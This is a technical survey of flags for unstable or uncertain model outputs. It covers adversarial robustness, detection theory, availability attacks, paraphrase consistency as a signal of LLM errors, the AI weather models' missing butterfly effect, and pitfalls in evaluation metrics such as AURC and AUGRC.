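Testing with random noise samples typical changes, while an attacker searches for the worst one. The difference is large when a system has many inputs. A random change of length 0.4 to a picture with 150,528 values typically moves it only about 0.001 in any particular direction, but an attacker who knows which direction matters can move it the full 0.4 that way. A system may therefore keep the same answer through thousands of random changes and still change it under a chosen one of the same size.

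A smoothing certificate holds against an attacker because it covers every change within its radius. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds on average if the method allows for the worst permitted change. Responsiveness verification doesn't protect against an attacker, because an attacker can choose one of the rare changes that flip the answer.

Flags that lack a mathematical guarantee have a poor record against attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that researchers have defeated many detectors of manipulated inputs when they knew how the detectors worked. It considers three kinds of defense resilient, including randomized smoothing.

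#### Why detection is hard

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting tampering in a picture is closely linked to classifying the tampered picture correctly, even though detection seems easier.

Tramèr's detector either classifies an input or rejects it. It is robust on a picture at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct class or rejects. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

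1. Run the detector on the input, and if it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and return the class of that one.

Suppose an attacker has changed the picture by at most $\epsilon/2$. A search within $\epsilon/2$ of the changed picture must succeed, because the original is in that range and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong class, so the result is correct.

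Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three, or correct one.

The classifier is impractical because the search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network, but the theorem is useful for checking claims about detectors. Suppose a detector is claimed to be robust on 90 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, when each pixel value can change by up to 8 of 255 levels. This implies a classifier that is robust on 90 percent of them for changes of up to 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier reached about 79 percent without extra training data. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known, though none of the papers mentioned this.

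The theorem doesn't rule out these claims, because an efficient detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness from unlimited computing time, and that the limiting factor seems to be training data, and the construction needs no more of it than the detector did. This reply describes the current state of research, so the theorem only gives reason to doubt the claims. The theorem also covers only worst-case changes, so a flag for ordinary camera noise or typing errors can work well without implying a breakthrough in robust classification.

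Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for distance $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently classified neighbor within $\epsilon/2$. A system that abstains when it has no certificate does approximately this. The drawback is that this approach also rejects unaltered inputs near a decision boundary.

### Misusing the flag

An attacker who can't force a wrong answer may try to make the system abstain instead. Cohen and colleagues point out that someone can alter a picture so that the vote is almost tied. The correct class still has the majority, as the certificate guarantees, but the system can't confirm this from a limited number of votes, so it abstains. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) shows that attackers who tamper with the training data can also make a certified system abstain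 whenever they want.

If people handle the flagged cases, such an attack floods them with work. A clinic whose system normally flags 1 percent of 10,000 scans a day needs enough radiologists to review 100, but an attacker could make the system flag all 10,000. The 2021 paper concludes that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full workload.

An attacker can also trigger a fallback that uses more computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a version that runs the full certificate only on pictures that fail the quicker test. It averaged 829 runs per picture on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who made every picture fail could raise the average to about 2,000.

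Flags can also help analysts find real attacks. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that passed its uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 pages that attackers had altered to evade detection. The analysts would have had to review 46 cases, on average, to find each one.

#### False uncertainty

The operator can misuse a flag too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model report low confidence for them and sends them into a slow review, where many will give up.

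To show that this is feasible, they trained a model on loan data and lowered its confidence for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2 percent of all applicants. Accuracy was 91.7 percent before the change and 91.8 percent after, and predictions for the targeted group remained about 94 percent correct, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have missed the lowered confidence.

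Calibration reveals the manipulation, because the model is right about the targeted group far more often than its confidence implies. Confidential Guardian lets an auditor check this without seeing the model. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
2. The operator commits cryptographically to one model, so that it can't swap in another during the audit.
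3. The operator proves that the confidence for each case came from this model.
4. The operator proves that, within each range of confidence, the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy is below a public limit.

In the loan experiment, the gap in the affected range was 11 percentage points. That range also included untargeted applicants whose predictions had the same confidence, which made the gap smaller than it would have been for the targeted applicants alone.

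The proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case for the loan model. For an image model, it took 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of data transfer per picture, so an audit with 1,000 pictures would take almost four days. The proof would probably require too much time and data transfer to be practical for today's large language models.

Honest models can also be poorly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bad intent. A passed audit means little if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group. In their tests, detection became less reliable as they removed members of that group from the reference cases.

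Confidential Guardian also checks whether a model's confidence is calibrated, not how sensitive its answers are to noise. An operator who refuses applicants when the model's answer flips under perturbation could use stronger perturbations on some applicants than on others, and a calibration check wouldn't expose this. An auditor would need proof that every applicant faced the same perturbations and threshold.

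## Does an unstable answer mean a wrong answer?

Unstable answers are wrong more often than stable ones, but the correlation is weak. A model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing of a question, or change a right answer when the question is reworded. Sometimes the answer changes because the question has two meanings.

### Why instability should predict error

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measure how far a model agrees with itself. They reword a question $k$ times, answer each version with random sampling switched off, and calculate the share of versions that get the most common answer:

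$$\mathrm{PC}@k(x) = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to paraphrase $i$. Suppose six of ten paraphrases get the same answer, so the agreement is 0.6. If the question has only one right answer, at most six of the answers can be right, so the error rate is at least 40 percent. Low agreement therefore guarantees a high error rate, but a model with high agreement may still be repeating the same wrong answer.

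The paper's title goes further and claims that hallucinations live in variance, but this is true by definition, whatever the experiments show. Flouro and Chadwick use "hallucination" only for answers that change between equivalent prompts, and they classify stable wrong answers as bias or missing knowledge.

The experiments use one very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose average agreement was 23.8 percent. Agreement rose to 55.9 percent after Flouro and Chadwick removed 32 percent of the model's parameters in stages while training it to imitate a larger model. But in a separate test with 50 questions of each type, agreement on school mathematics rose only from 0.296 to 0.316, and agreement on factual questions fell from 0.440 to 0.232. Flouro and Chadwick explain the fall as a collapse onto stable wrong answers, which is hard to follow, because lower agreement means that the answers varied more.

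One question did show such a collapse. When asked for the largest planet, the original model gave varying answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The compressed model gave the same wrong answer, "the largest planet is the sun", to six of ten paraphrases, which raised its agreement from 0.2 to 0.6.

### Agreement across contexts

A larger study tests the link directly. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question as it is and put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, a word problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace begins with "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with various added sentences, and compare the two distributions. Their score, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

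$$C3(x) = 1 - D\big(P(y \mid x),\ \bar P(y \mid x')\big)$$

where $\bar P(y \mid x')$ is the average distribution of answers over the altered versions and $D$ is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a model answers A in 90 percent of runs without the added sentences and 60 percent with them, and $D$ is total variation, C3 is 0.7. (Wu and colleagues mainly use a different distance, which compares the answers by similarity, but a simpler one preserved most of the signal.)

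They compared C3 with resampling the same prompt, paraphrasing it, and asking the model for its confidence. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models. The newest of these, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (word problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
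| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU, high school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

Unstable answers were clearly more likely to be wrong on five of the six benchmarks. C3 had the highest average on all six, leading resampling by 0.015 to 0.079. On SimpleQA, it also cut expected calibration error from 0.393 to 0.166, so it was much less likely than resampling to give high scores to wrong answers.

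The exception is the statistics questions, where C3 was close to guessing and plain resampling did better for four of the 16 models. With Llama-3.1 70B, for instance, resampling reached 0.598 and C3 0.549. For GPT-4.1-mini, even stated confidence beat both. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions that models consistently got wrong, and they attribute this to shared misconceptions.

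Paraphrasing did worse than resampling on every benchmark, which Wu and colleagues attribute to paraphrases that change the question's meaning. Cox and colleagues found the reverse on trivia questions. Adding a sentence leaves the question's wording unchanged, and across 26 models it did not systematically raise or lower the number of right answers.

C3 can also miss errors. A model that guesses evenly between two answers, both with and without the extra sentence, has a C3 of 1 even though it is wrong half the time. C3 predicts errors only because guessed answers also tend to change with the context.

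### Stable errors

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) shows that the same wrong answer can come from two different faults. In its example, a question about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The version trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy that the alternative, amoxicillin, does not share. A doctor who shuffled the options would notice the first model's fault, but would trust the second model's wrong answer more because it stayed the same.

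Estimates of how common such errors are differ widely. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked Llama 3 8B each reading question ten times, and for about 12 percent of its wrong answers, all ten texts were identical. This criterion is strict because it excludes wrong answers repeated in different words. With the 80 percent agreement threshold used in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, the share was 60 percent.

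Neither figure comes from a thorough attempt to get the model to change its wrong answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) made such an attempt in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took factual questions that the models had answered wrongly and tried about ten paraphrases of each, along with different instructions and sampling settings. For 62 percent of the wrong answers, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36 percent, every variant produced a confident wrong answer, and for the remaining 2 percent, the model expressed uncertainty at least once.

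The 36 percent is an upper limit on stable errors in this test, because "never right" includes questions on which the model switched between wrong answers. Testing more paraphrases could only lower it. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share of questions it never got right fell to 4 percent, and the share on which it expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. Much of what looks like a firm false belief may therefore be a guess the model made because it wasn't told it could say "I don't know". But a single "I don't know" among all the variants was enough to count a question as uncertain, so a user who asked once might still get the confident answer.

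Errors that stay the same across samples limit any flag based on disagreement. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on those that did not. The second result is nearly inevitable, because they selected these errors for agreement across 15 samples, so the entropy was about zero and no right answer could score lower. The decline in other detectors, which don't rely on disagreement, is more informative. The AUROC of probes trained on the model's activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86.

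In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, unstable errors became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of stable errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, a disagreement flag will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

The share of errors that are unstable also varies by subject. Ganesh and colleagues counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer at least 80 percent of the time. Most errors were stable on TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, while a much larger share were unstable on Med-HALT's medical exam questions. They also compared the averages of four common uncertainty scores across 16 older models. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between stable and unstable answers.

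They conclude from this that detectors track consistency and not correctness. That is too strong for Med-HALT, where three of the four scores also differed between right and wrong answers. The tests also compare only average scores, so they are little help in judging how well a score ranks individual answers.

A model can make a stable error about a fact it knows. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examines cases in which the model can access the fact, but a strong association with something in the prompt overrides it every time. Rewording the prompt to remove that association might reveal the error.

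To catch stable errors, a system needs information from outside the model. Llama-3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answers and added a probe on the second model's activations, which raised the AUROC on stable errors to 0.81–0.93. But in Kim and colleagues' comparison, methods that supplied external knowledge corrected only about 20 percent of the answers that no rewording could fix.

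### Right answers that come and go

In the opposite case, the model has the right answer but produces it only under some wordings. Kim and colleagues call the errors it makes under other wordings semantic illusions. The term comes from the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah.

The knowledge is often harder to elicit than the name suggests. On the typical question of this type, Gemma answered 17 percent of 30 paraphrases correctly and Llama 13 percent. A majority vote across the paraphrases would usually still pick a wrong answer, and with so many attempts, some of the right answers may be luck.

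Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, offer better evidence that models store facts they can't reliably produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways:

- To see whether a model had stored the fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it supply the answer.
- To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked in the direction of the text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model had to get all four right in most of its attempts.

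GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but, without extended reasoning, failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The passage may help a model guess, so the 95 to 98 percent figure is probably somewhat high. A reversed question is also more than a paraphrase, and a model may fail it the same way every time. The study therefore shows that access to facts is uneven, but not how much of this unevenness would appear as flips.

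When a right answer is unstable, a flag on it correctly warns of sensitivity but wrongly suggests an error. GPT-4.1 often gave such answers on TruthfulQA, where it was correct under the original wording but not under all the others. Wu and colleagues found many similar cases in HumanEval, where models solved programming tasks but changed their solutions after an irrelevant sentence was added. They suspect that the models had memorized some of the tasks. Someone who only wants the program can ignore the flag, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next task.

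### Questions with two meanings

The answer to "When did the team win the championship?" depends on the team and the championship. A model that gives 1998 in one run and 2010 in the next may be right both times, and it should ask which team the user means.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, try to detect such questions from the instability they cause. They argue that a language model is the wrong tool for rewording them. It has to interpret a question in order to paraphrase it, so all its paraphrases may share one reading, and the disagreement disappears. They use mechanical edits that involve no understanding:

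1. A program swaps single words for dictionary synonyms, expands contractions, replaces "who" with "which person", or adds an opening such as "Hey so".
2. The model answers the original question five times and each edited version once.
3. A score measures how far all these answers disagree in meaning, and a high score marks the question as ambiguous.

The method's AUROC for telling ambiguous from clear questions, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.62 to 0.64 in three families of models, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best method without edits. It reached 0.79 on one set of questions about photographs. On questions with a long Wikipedia passage, two of the three models scored about 0.5, probably because the passage steered them to one reading. A small test supported the argument about paraphrasing. A version of the method that edits only the most influential words had an AUROC of 0.708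 on the photograph questions, which fell to 0.637 when a language model did the rewording.

The method only partly separates ambiguity from faults in the model. It assumes that a clear question will get the same answer after a trivial edit, but much of the evidence in earlier sections shows that the answer often changes. With Gemma 3 27B on the photographs, the method flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly half of these false alarms were counting questions, which the model was bad at. At these rates, if one in ten of a service's questions were ambiguous, only about 23 percent of the flagged questions would be ambiguous.

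Adding the missing details, the team and the competition, to the question would better separate the causes. If the answers then agree, the question was the problem, and if they still disagree, the problem is the model.

### Too stable for the weather

All the tests so far treat stability as desirable. In the atmosphere, however, even a tiny change eventually alters the correct answer. Small differences grow quickly in storm clouds, spread to larger scales and affect weather patterns across the planet after about two weeks. This is the butterfly effect, and a good weather model should reproduce it.

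Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran an AI model from several starting states that differed very slightly. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect, whereas they grow rapidly in conventional models, which solve the equations of physics.

This matters because forecasters use the same test to measure confidence. They run a model from many slightly different starting points and treat the spread of the forecasts as a sign of how uncertain the weather is. If the model damps the differences, the forecasts agree for longer than they should. The researchers' institute at LMU Munich says the AI model would significantly overestimate how predictable the weather is. The practical harm is limited for now because errors in measuring the atmosphere are still much larger than the differences in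 this experiment.

Later models have done only a little better. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, tested several and found none that reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no accelerated error growth. Others did, but it came from numerical noise in the computation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports on four recent models designed to produce a range of forecasts. In these, errors spread correctly from small to large scales, but very small errors still grew too slowly at first.

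Yet AI models beat the best conventional ones on many common measures of accuracy. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) traces their accuracy and their missing butterfly effect to the same cause. If that is right, engineers may find it hard to restore the sensitivity without losing some accuracy.

### Does training for consistency remove errors or only the warning?

An obvious remedy for instability is to train a model to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. Whether this reduces errors depends on which answer the training favors.

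Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in every wording, gives the same wrong answer to 10, and switches between a right and a wrong answer on the other 20. It answers 12 of those 20 correctly in 70 percent of wordings, and the other 8 correctly in 30 percent. If each question is asked once, in a randomly chosen wording, the model makes 19.2 errors on average. If training makes the model always give its most frequent answer to each question, it gets the 12 right and the 8 wrong. With the 10 it always got wrong, that makes 18 errors.

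The model is now perfectly consistent but hardly more accurate, and an operator can no longer use instability to find likely errors. Before training, the operator could pass the 20 unstable answers to a person, leaving 10 errors among the other 80, a rate of 12.5 percent. After training, no answers are flagged, and the error rate is 18 percent. Training toward known correct answers could make all 20 answers stable and right, but the improvement would then come from being given the correct answers, and it may not extend to questions outside the training set.

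There is little direct evidence on which of these happens in practice. The compressed model that named the sun as the largest planet is one case of a lost warning. Ganesh and colleagues' results suggest this may happen more broadly. Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on Med-HALT (34.8 and 34.6 percent), but reordering the options changed the first model's answer on 60.5 percent of questions and the second's on 31.0 percent. The newer model was far more stable but no more accurate, so more of its errors were stable. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and neither this result nor the compressed model's came from training specifically for consistency.

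Li and colleagues tested the reverse approach by training three small models to vary their answers more. One kind of training supplied several wordings of the correct answer to each question, and the other taught the model to prefer a varied set of answers to a repetitive one. The trained models varied their wording on all questions, but the meaning of their answers diverged mainly when they were wrong. The average AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting errors, over three models and three benchmarks, rose from 0.712 to 0.761 with both kinds of training combined. Ordinary training on single answers raised it to 0.736, so about half of the gain came from the variety.

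## How can one tell whether a flag works?

One tests a flag by comparing it with what it should predict, which may be flips or wrong answers. A flag that predicts one well may not predict the other well.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 flip under rewording and 20 are wrong, with 6 in both groups. A flag that marks exactly the 10 flips has an AUROC of 1 for predicting flips. But it marks only 6 of the 20 wrong answers, along with 4 of the 80 right ones, so its AUROC for predicting errors is about 0.63. (The predictability metrics for agents concern errors, not flips.)

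Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found a similar split in systems that rank candidates. They measured confidence by the gap between the top two candidates' scores. With Exomiser, a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, keeping only the 10 percent of ultra-rare cases with the largest gap raised accuracy from 13.3 to 29.0 percent. But in a literature search, the gap was the worst of three signals for telling whether the list contained a relevant document. They also prove that, without known answers, one can't tell from the scores whether the gap will work better than the top score. A tester therefore needs cases labeled for the outcome the flag is meant to predict.

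If a flag counts disagreements among five paraphrases and the tester uses the same five to define a flip, the flag will score perfectly whatever it measures. The tester has to label flips using new paraphrases, and also resubmit the unaltered question the same number of times to measure run-to-run variation. Song and colleagues propose a measure that needs no correct answers, based on how an uncertainty score responds to temperature. But a score can rise with temperature on every question without showing which answers are fragile.

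### Risk and coverage

Suppose a system ranks ten answers from most to least stable, and those at ranks 4, 8, 9 and 10 are wrong. The operator can have it give only the top-ranked answers.

| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 90% | 3 of 9 | 33% |
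| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk jumps at 40 percent coverage because the answer at rank 4 is wrong but looks stable.

At 70 percent coverage, no ranking could do better, because only six of the ten answers are right. In general, a model with accuracy $p$ that answers a share $c$ of cases can be right on at most $p/c$ of the cases it answers. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking this limit before comparing flags. In their tests, eight small open models named the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6 percent of cases, so even a perfect flag could raise accuracy to at most 46 percent at 10 percent coverage.

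A curve can also include cutoffs that the operator can't use. A flag that counts flips among five paraphrases has only six possible values. If none of the top seven answers flipped, their order is arbitrary, so the system can't pick out the first three.

#### The area under the curve

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

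Here $N$ is the number of answers and $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most stable. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this estimates the expected risk if someone picked the coverage at random, so lower is better.

The example has an AURC of 0.174. This figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the model's accuracy as well as the ranking. With the same four errors, a perfect ranking would give 0.113 and a random one would average 0.40. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a normalized AURC that measures where a result falls between these two values. On this scale, the example is 79 percent of the way from random to perfect.

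AURC also gives too much weight to errors near the top of the list, since the first answer counts in every $R_k$. Among 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one in the middle. A worse system can therefore get a better AURC. In the table below, system A makes two errors, at ranks 1 and 10 of ten, and system B makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 6, but B gets the better AURC.

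| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.165 |

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) reports the same reversal between two real image classifiers. A few confident errors caused it, mostly on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A handful of labeling mistakes can therefore change which system looks better.

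#### The corrected version

Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. It divides the number of wrong answers given by the number of all cases, including those the system declined. At 70 percent coverage, the risk in the ten-answer example becomes 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 7. AUGRC is the average of this risk over all coverages, so it gives the average share of incoming cases that end as undetected errors. It also has a simple formula:

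$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $A$ is the AUROC for ranking its errors. In the example, $a$ is 0.6 and $A$ is 0.875, which gives 0.11. Improving either one always improves AUGRC. When Traub and colleagues used it to compare 13 confidence scores, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

If two flags rank the answers of the same model, $a$ in the formula is the same for both, so AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC. AUGRC adds information mainly when the systems differ in accuracy.

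*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) shows that comparing systems by AUGRC also takes many labels. To find the more accurate of two classifiers, one needs the correct answers only where their predictions differ. For AUGRC, an error that both classifiers make can still decide the comparison, because one may rank it higher than the other does. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the disagreements settled every choice by accuracy and none by AUGRC. The smallest set of labels that could settle a choice by AUGRC contained, on average, more than half of all labels. For tied scores, Kuboyama averages over every possible order.

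Not everyone has adopted AUGRC. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, use the difference between a system's AURC and that of a perfect ranking. Traub and colleagues object that this difference still depends on accuracy. Others want a measure that reflects how much harm each error does. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives every question its own penalty for error, whereas AURC normally treats a wrong drug dose like a wrong trivia answer. AUGRC can accommodate unequal penalties if someone supplies them.

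### Thresholds and rare flips

AUROC can't be used to set a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is multiplied by ten, AUROC stays the same but the old threshold no longer works.

Moving a system to a new site can have a similar effect. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. At Stanford, one still ranked X-rays by signs of edema (fluid in the lungs) with an AUROC above 0.82. But at the threshold chosen with the original hospital's data, it detected 0.8 percent of edema cases, down from 42.4 percent. The classifier was scoring disease, but a flag's threshold can fail in the same way.

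*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) sets a threshold for each of several target risks and measures how far the actual risk on test data is from the target. If the targets are 5 and 10 percent and the actual risks are 8 and 11 percent, the average difference is 2 percentage points.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common flips are, although the number of false alarms does. Take a flag that catches 80 percent of flips and wrongly marks 10 percent of stable answers. If 2 percent of answers flip, then among 10,000 answers:

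- 200 flip, and the flag catches 160 of them.
- 9,800 are stable, and the flag wrongly marks 980 of them.
- Of the 1,140 flags, only 160 are true, or 14 percent.

Six out of seven warnings are false, and people may start to ignore them. The flag is still useful, because only 0.45 percent of the unmarked answers flip. For half of the warnings to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent.

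Test sets often hide this problem because positive cases are much more common in them. If half of all answers flipped, 89 percent of the same flag's warnings would be true. In four of the six test sets for detecting false answers that *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined, exactly half of the answers were false. Accuracy, by contrast, can look misleadingly high when flips are rare, because a flag that never warns is usually right. Zeng and colleagues' skill score therefore subtracts the result of a constant guess.

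### Weak baselines and leaky data

A new flag can look impressive if nobody compares it with a simpler method. In DECOY, for example, the entropy of the next token did about as well as a trained probe. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested ways to predict false statements in AI-written descriptions of chest X-rays. A model with four features, including confidence, had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for one that used only the length of the text.

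Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods against a control that compares only the wording of the false answer with that of the reference answer. On HaluEval, a popular test set, this control had an AUROC of 0.98. The set's format puts both the correct and the false answer in the prompt, so a detector can do well by detecting differences in wording. The control serves only to check the test set, since a deployed system would not have the reference answer.

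When models wrote their own answers, most of the 22 methods did little better than chance. The exceptions were two supervised probes, which reached about 0.91 on one set. On the other set, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. However, RAGTruth's test portion had only about 100 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.06, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability.

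Scores also rise when related items appear in both the training and the test data. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, had models answer each question ten times. If these answers are split at random, about 94 percent of the questions end up in both the training and the test set. A detector can then recognize a hard question instead of a wrong answer. On one benchmark, splitting at random instead of keeping all answers to a question together raised the AUROC of an existing detector, HARP, from 0.677 to 0.810, and that of the paper's own detector from 0.793 to 0.911.

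The same applies to paraphrases, which are even more alike than separate answers. Sharma and colleagues also calculate AUROC by comparing right and wrong answers only within the same question. A detector that only recognizes hard questions gets 0.5 on this measure.

### Labels that share the flag's mistakes

Even a good paraphrase filter can leave many false flips in the data. Suppose 5 percent of paraphrases change the question's meaning and always change the answer, and the model also flips on 5 percent of the valid ones. About half of the recorded flips are then correct answers to a different question.

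These false flips can make a flag look more accurate than it is. Questions that are hard to paraphrase can produce disagreement both among answers to the flag's own paraphrases and among answers to the tester's. The flag then appears to predict instability when it is predicting bad paraphrases. Song and colleagues acknowledge that altered questions may drift in meaning, and they reweight them by similarity. Faghih and colleagues' stricter check removed about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent mismatches on school mathematics. But neither study measured how much invalid paraphrases inflate a flag's AUROC.

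When a flag is tested on whether it catches errors, the program that grades the answers can cause a similar problem. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the overlap score is 0.29. With a common threshold of 0.3, the grader marks this correct answer wrong because it is long. A flag that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens also penalizes long answers, so it appears to have caught an error.

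In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that such shared biases favor some methods over others, while random grading mistakes pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method. They also compared eight uncertainty methods using seven graders. Answer length alone was competitive with the other methods under word-overlap graders but ranked last under language-model judges. Those judges also agreed best with people on 450 answers checked by hand.

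The effect can be large. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a score computed from Mistral 7B's token probabilities on one set of questions had an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE-L and 0.584 under a language-model judge. This is a fall of 31 percent, though the paper reports 45.9 percent because it divides by the lower figure. Semantic entropy was less affected, and its average rose slightly with Llama 3.1 8B.

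Length can also be a real predictor of error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports no recurring link between uncertainty scores and length, but in its only dataset with widely varying lengths, one model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of responses to 85 percent in the longest. Longer answers may contain more claims that can be wrong. A tester should therefore check the grader for length bias and include length as a baseline.

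### Choices made on the test data

A researcher who tries many versions of a flag and reports the best result on the test data is partly reporting luck. If 20 unrelated scores are all useless and each measured AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, the best measured AUROC will be about 0.59 on average.

The choice of layers can affect how well a flag appears to work. Sharma and colleagues used layers 15 to 23 throughout, but also published results for seven other ranges in Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the best range after seeing these results would have raised AUROC by 2.2 points on one benchmark and 3.2 on another. Some of this gain may be real, since earlier layers did better on both benchmarks, but confirming it would take new data.

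*Grounding Probes* (2026) discloses several such choices. Its method combines two scores, and the researchers used the evaluation data to choose the weight between them from 21 values. The main result is the best of eight pairs of models, on data already used to score about 944 configurations. The researchers chose the layer using only the training data, however. They say a proper test would need a third set of data, because both scores had already been fitted to the training set.

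### New kinds of noise

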